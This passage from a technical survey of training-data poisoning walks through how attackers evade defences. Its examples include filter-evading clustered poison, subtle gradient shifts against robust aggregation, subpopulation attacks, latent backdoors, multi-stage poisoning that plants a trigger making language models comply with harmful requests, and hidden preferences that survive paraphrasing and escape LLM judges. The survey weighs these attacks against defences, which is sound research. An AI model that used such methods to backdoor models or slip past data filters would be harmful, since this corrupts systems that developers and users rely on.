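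- On the training data, the randomly chosen rule's expected error exceeds the best rule's by at most $(\log m)/t$, even when nobody has poisoned anything. A larger $t$ reduces this cost.
- Poisoning a share $\eta$ changes each rule's measured error by at most $\eta$, which can change the learner's predictions with a probability of order $t\eta$. A smaller $t$ reduces this risk.

The two are equal at $t = \sqrt{(\log m)/\eta}$, where each is of order $\sqrt{\eta \log m}$. With 1,000 rules and 0.1% of the data poisoned, that is about 8%. For infinite classes of rules, the learner first uses a small random sample to choose a finite set of representative rules.

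The protection can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random numbers in advance. In the coin example, an attacker who knew which 100 records the learner would draw could alter all of them. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by having the learner work out the probability $p$ that the randomised method would predict "heads". The learner then draws one number $r$ between 0 and 1 and predicts "heads" if $r$ is at most $p$. An attacker who knows $r$ can change the answer only if the poison moves $p$ from one side of $r$ to the other. If poison can move $p$ by at most 0.08, this is possible for at most 8% of the values of $r$. For a neural network, estimating $p$ would mean training many models with different random choices, and the analysis does not count that computation.

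## Attacks that get past these defences

Most successful attacks break an assumption the defence depends on. The attacker may choose poison that looks normal, concentrate it where clean data are scarce, or place it in a component the defence treats as clean.

### Poisoned points that support one another

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters for removing suspicious examples from the training data of linear classifiers. Two filters measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, and one measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. Another measured how far the example departs from the main patterns of variation in the data, and the last used the classifier's loss on the example. Each filter removed 5% of the examples in each class, which was enough to stop every earlier attack the researchers tried.

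They then designed attacks to evade the filters. With the filters in place, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

The attacks exploit the filters' reliance on data that already include the poison to estimate what is normal. A lone odd point stands out because it has no close neighbours and a high loss. Points in a tight cluster have one another as neighbours, and the model is more likely to fit them because fitting one means fitting them all. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not weaken the attack for two common linear classifiers, under a mild condition on the filter, since copies of just two points, one per class, can have the same effect as any more varied set. Without clustering, one of their attacks could not raise the spam classifier's error above 11% against two of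 the filters.

Stronger regularisation sometimes increased the error. The attacker designed the poison for one penalty strength, and the experimenters varied the penalty from a tenth to ten times that value. With a filter based on distance from the class centre, the error generally rose with the penalty, because a heavily penalised model could not fit both the poison and the clean data. With the filter based on loss, a stronger penalty could help, because it exposed some of the poison. Demontis and colleagues had found in 2019 that regularisation reduces the damage, but they used about 500 training examples and no filter.

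The attacker in the main tests knew the training data, the test data and the defence. With this knowledge, the two strongest attacks raised the spam filter's error to 22.6% and 23.7%. They still raised it to 16.5% and 19.0% when the attacker didn't have the test data.

Clustering doesn't affect a certificate from voting, because the certificate depends only on the number of poisoned points. But 3% of 25,000 film reviews is 750 points, and certifying a prediction against that many insertions takes at least 1,500 base models, each trained on about 17 reviews.

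### Small changes to many parameters

Robust averages of gradients also work by discounting values that lie far from the rest. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hostile workers can do great harm while keeping their values close to the others. Honest workers' values differ because each worker trains on different data. If hostile workers shift every parameter by an amount within this variation, no single value looks suspicious, but the combined effect is large.

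In one example, 24 of 50 workers are hostile. To form a majority on one side of the average, they need only two honest workers whose values happen to lie further out on that side. If the values follow a normal distribution, the hostile workers can probably move the median of each parameter by 1.75 standard deviations.

Krum, which picks the worker closest to its neighbours, has a different weakness. Suppose honest values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters, and a hostile worker's values all lie $z\sigma$ from the average. The expected squared distances are

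$$\text{honest to honest: } 2\sigma^2 d \qquad\qquad \text{hostile to honest: } (1+z^2)\,\sigma^2 d$$

For any $z$ below 1, the hostile worker is closer to the honest workers than they are to one another, so Krum tends to choose it. With a million parameters and $z = 0.5$, the total shift is $500\sigma$. Krum's guarantee still holds, because it allows a squared error of several times $\sigma^2 d$.

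The attack in *A little is enough* reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50% when 20% of the workers were hostile. Another form of the attack planted backdoors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 models without reducing their accuracy. The same values sent by hostile workers worked against the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, a rule that combines the first two. The attacker did not need to see the honest workers' data. The paper's conference version (2019) reports the share of hostile workers as under 25% and adds results on CIFAR-100, where the backdoor reduced accuracy.

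The conference abstract of *A Little Is Enough* states that the attack depends on honest gradients varying enough. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, asked whether its main message was a tautology, since it amounts to saying that defences fail outside their own assumptions. That is true of the theorems, but developers also need to know whether the assumptions hold in ordinary training, and in the paper's experiments they did not. The attack is more limited if the batches are large, or if the attacker can only poison data and not control a worker.

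### Outnumbering the clean data in one small group

A defence may tolerate 1% poison across a dataset and still fail for a small group within it. Suppose 40 of 50,000 training examples come from one group, and an attacker adds 60 similar examples with the wrong label. The poison is 0.12% of the dataset but 60% of the examples of that kind. Just as a median breaks down when half the values are bad, a model that relies on nearby examples can fail within one region of the data.

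In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) call this a subpopulation attack. It aims to raise the error on one group without changing it elsewhere. Unlike targeted poisoning, it also affects members of the group that the attacker has never seen, and unlike a backdoor it needs no trigger. Their attacker could only add examples and did not know the training set, but had a separate sample of similar data.

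Adding 126 poisoned points, about 0.5% of the training set, raised the error rate to 74% on one of the most vulnerable groups of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on other images stayed about the same. The table shows attacks on two other tasks, predicting whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 and classifying faces by gender. The groups were defined by recorded characteristics such as race, and the attacker added mislabelled examples in proportion to each group's size. The figures are the average increase in error, in percentage points, over the most affected groups.

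| Task | Groups averaged | Poison half the group's size | Poison equal to the group's size | Poison twice the group's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Worst 1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 |
| Income | Worst 5 | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Income | Worst 10 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
| Faces | Worst 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Faces | Worst 5 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Faces | Worst 10 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 14.4 |

The damage falls quickly after the worst-hit group. On the income data, doubling the amount of poison sometimes reduced the damage, probably because the groups were so small that a few test examples could change the result. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that groups in the same data still differed widely in vulnerability under stronger attacks.

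On CIFAR-10, the attack worked better on groups that a neural network already represents as distinct. The experimenters sorted the images into 100 clusters twice, once by pixels and once by the representation in the network's fourth layer. The average damage to the worst five clusters was 18.7 points with pixels and 32.7 points with the fourth layer. When a model treats a group separately, poison can change its answers for that group without affecting other inputs. Feldman's long-tail argument implies that an accurate model has to learn rare kinds of input from a few examples, and the attacker exploits this.

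Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, models that make local decisions, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, cannot avoid this weakness. They also report limitations in SEVER and in TRIM, which Jagielski and Oprea had helped to develop.

A voting certificate applies to one prediction at a time, so it holds wherever the poison is. But covering 126 insertions takes at least 252 base models, and Levine and Feizi's vote of 250 models on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of only 55.65%. Testing may be more practical. The errors appear on ordinary members of the group, so a developer who measures accuracy separately for many small groups might notice them, given enough trustworthy test examples from each group.

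### Poison in what the base models share

The certificate for partition aggregation does not cover poison in anything that all the base models share, such as the image features in Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised method or the pretrained model in Ghitu and Wicker's tests.

Yao and colleagues described "latent" backdoors in 2019. According to Northeastern University's *Lecture6 CS7775*, these lie in a pretrained model and become active only after fine-tuning. A developer who tested the model for the backdoor's behaviour before fine-tuning could therefore miss the poison.

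A developer could build the base models on several different pretrained models. With five pretrained models and 100 base models built on each, a backdoor in one pretrained model could control 100 votes, so a prediction with a lead of more than 200 votes would not change. But the five may have been pretrained on much the same web text, so the same poisoned documents could affect all of them.

### Poison at several stages of training

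Language models usually go through several rounds of training after pretraining, often with data from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an attacker poisons more than one round. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The poisoning aimed to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase.

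They first fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that called for a refusal. They then trained it on pairs of responses that people had ranked. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from the pairs directly, while the other trains a reward model on them to score responses and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for a success rate above 90% straight after fine-tuning. Clean preference training by either method then reduced the rate to nearly zero. A developer might conclude that the backdoor was gone, but poisoning the preference data as well brought it back. These are the results for the smallest model with DPO:

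| Poisoned refusals in fine-tuning | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget between the stages works better than using it all in one. However, the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of examples. The last row shows that poison in the later stage has more effect.

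The two kinds of poisoning interacted more strongly with a reward model. Poisoning only the refusals or only 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect. Doing both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

These results come from one attacker who used the same trigger at both stages. Two attackers with different triggers did not help each other in this way. Each trigger had its own effect, and the later-stage trigger dominated when both were present.

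A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave some protection, because a poisoned reward model could no longer revive the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned the DPO stage instead, the backdoor persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

Voting can cover several training stages if the developer partitions the data at each stage and trains each base model only on its own share. An example changed at any stage then affects only one base model, so a radius of 20 covers 20 changes across all the partitioned stages combined. If the developer partitions only the fine-tuning data and uses the same preference data for every model, the certificate doesn't cover poisoned preference data.

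### Traits that survive paraphrasing

Augmentation and added noise work best against poison that depends on an exact detail. For text, the natural equivalent is to have another model paraphrase every example. This should remove rare strings and odd word choices, but it may preserve subtler patterns.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) builds on research into "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a preference from unrelated text written by another model that has it. In earlier work, this largely failed when the two models came from different families. *Phantom Transfer* achieved it across families using ordinary instructions and short answers. A teacher model, instructed to favour a chosen subject such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, wrote the answers. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned the subject or detectably favoured it, then fine-tuned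 other models on the rest.

The measure of success was how often the model named the chosen subject when asked in 50 different ways for its favourite leader, country and so on. Models trained on similar data without the hidden preference almost never named it. The table compares three treatments of the poisoned data: removing 10% of the examples at random, removing the examples flagged by a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, and paraphrasing every answer.

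| Model and subject | Random removal | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

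Paraphrasing lowered the average success rate from about 58% to 36%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal, which understates this drop, though most of the models still had a clear preference. They count 11 defences that the attack survived, but one of these is the random removal. Four others detect outliers or clusters in a numerical representation of the text. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack for Stalin but not for the other three subjects.

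It is still unclear why the preference survives. The researchers suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so one model can learn the preference from subtle wording in another's text. The attack was stronger with open-ended prompts, which give the teacher more freedom in what it writes.

The attack's main limitation is that it needs a lot of poisoned data. In the main experiments, the whole fine-tuning dataset came from the biased teacher. Success depended on the share of poisoned data, unlike in the results where a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size. For instance, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Even the backdoor version, in which mentions of Reagan brought out a preference for Catholicism, used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. A company that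 supplies the whole dataset could therefore carry out this attack, but an outsider who can slip in only a few hundred examples could not.

Adding clean data from other sources should weaken the attack by lowering the poisoned share of the training data, but partitioning would not, since it leaves that share unchanged. Questioning the finished model can also help detect the attack. A judge found something wrong in every test of the models with an ordinary hidden preference, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

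### Agreement among models trained on different sources

If one supplier may have poisoned everything it provides, a developer can compare what models learn from different suppliers' data. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These copies, called teachers, jointly write new responses to all the training prompts, and the developer trains a fresh copy of the base model on those responses.

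At each token, the simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}$$

A second rule starts from the base model and changes a token's probability only if all the teachers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of their changes. Suppose teacher A has learned a hidden preference for pandas and teacher B has learned nothing new:

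| Next word | Base model | Teacher A | Teacher B | Average of teachers | Minimum, rescaled | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 10% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Cat | 50% | 20% | 50% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Dog | 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

Averaging keeps half of the increase for "panda". The minimum keeps less, and the base-relative rule removes it completely.

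In one test, two sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also carried a hidden preference for pandas or eagles in lists of numbers. The student trained with the base-relative rule ended 86.17% of its answers with a joke, and its combined preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. Another test combined a useful task, recognising what a user wants, with harmful medical advice from some sources. The students were 86.4% to 87.5% accurate on the task, compared with 65.8% for the base model. Only 2.5% to 5% of their medical answers were bad, even when three of the four teachers had trained on harmful advice.

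Requiring every teacher to agree also discards useful behaviour that any one source doesn't teach. When three of four sources taught the joke, the minimum rule produced it in none of 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree produced it in 104. But three bad sources are then enough to introduce harmful behaviour. In the medical test, when three teachers had trained on harmful advice, this looser rule gave 36 bad answers out of 80.

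Narang and colleagues acknowledge that one attacker could pose as several suppliers, and they have not tested suppliers who adapt their data to the consensus rule. Their sources were also artificial, since teachers of the same type in the medical test trained on identical data and differed only in their random seed. All the teachers started from one base model, so poison in that model could affect them all. The hidden preferences came from lists of numbers, not the ordinary answers used in Phantom Transfer, so it is still unclear how well consensus would work against that attack.

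### Exceeding the certified budget

A certificate gives no information about attacks beyond its radius. A prediction certified against nine changes might flip after ten or survive a hundred. In Wang and Feizi's ImageNet tests, voting resisted some backdoors far larger than its certificate covered, but not others.

Other guarantees weaken gradually. Under differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, increasing the number of changes from ten to twenty reduces the lower bound on the attacker's expected loss from 37% of its clean value to 14%. For a convex model with an L2 penalty, doubling the number of replaced examples doubles the bound on how far the parameters can move. In these cases, a developer who underestimates the attacker still has some guarantee, though it may be too weak to matter.

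The budget also has to match how attackers obtain access. Someone who can post ten documents can often post a hundred, and a dishonest supplier can corrupt thousands of examples at once. To limit a supplier's influence, a developer could assign all of its data to one base model instead of hashing each example separately. Each corrupt supplier would then control only one vote, and a radius of three would protect against three such suppliers, however much data they provided. But each base model would be trained on a single supplier's data, and may do badly on anything missing from it.

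### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

Stopping a known attack shows only that a defence works against that attack. At a given budget, a defence's accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between two figures that a developer can measure:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the worst attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}$$

A better proof can raise the lower bound on a defence's robustness, and a better attack can reduce the upper bound. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured both bounds on handwritten digits and found them close. EPIC and iTrim have only an upper bound, from attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

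In tests by Draganov and colleagues, language-model judges caught every poisoned example from five known attacks, including two that hid information in harmless-looking answers. But a judge given exact details of how the Phantom Transfer attack worked caught at most 5.8% of its poisoned examples.

An adaptive attack must account for the whole training procedure, including how the developer chooses settings such as the penalty. Even a small mismatch between the attacker's assumptions and the actual procedure can make a defence look stronger than it is. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed their poison for one loss function and tested it against a developer who used a slightly different one. The loss-based filter removed much of the danger, although it had failed when the attacker knew the right loss function.
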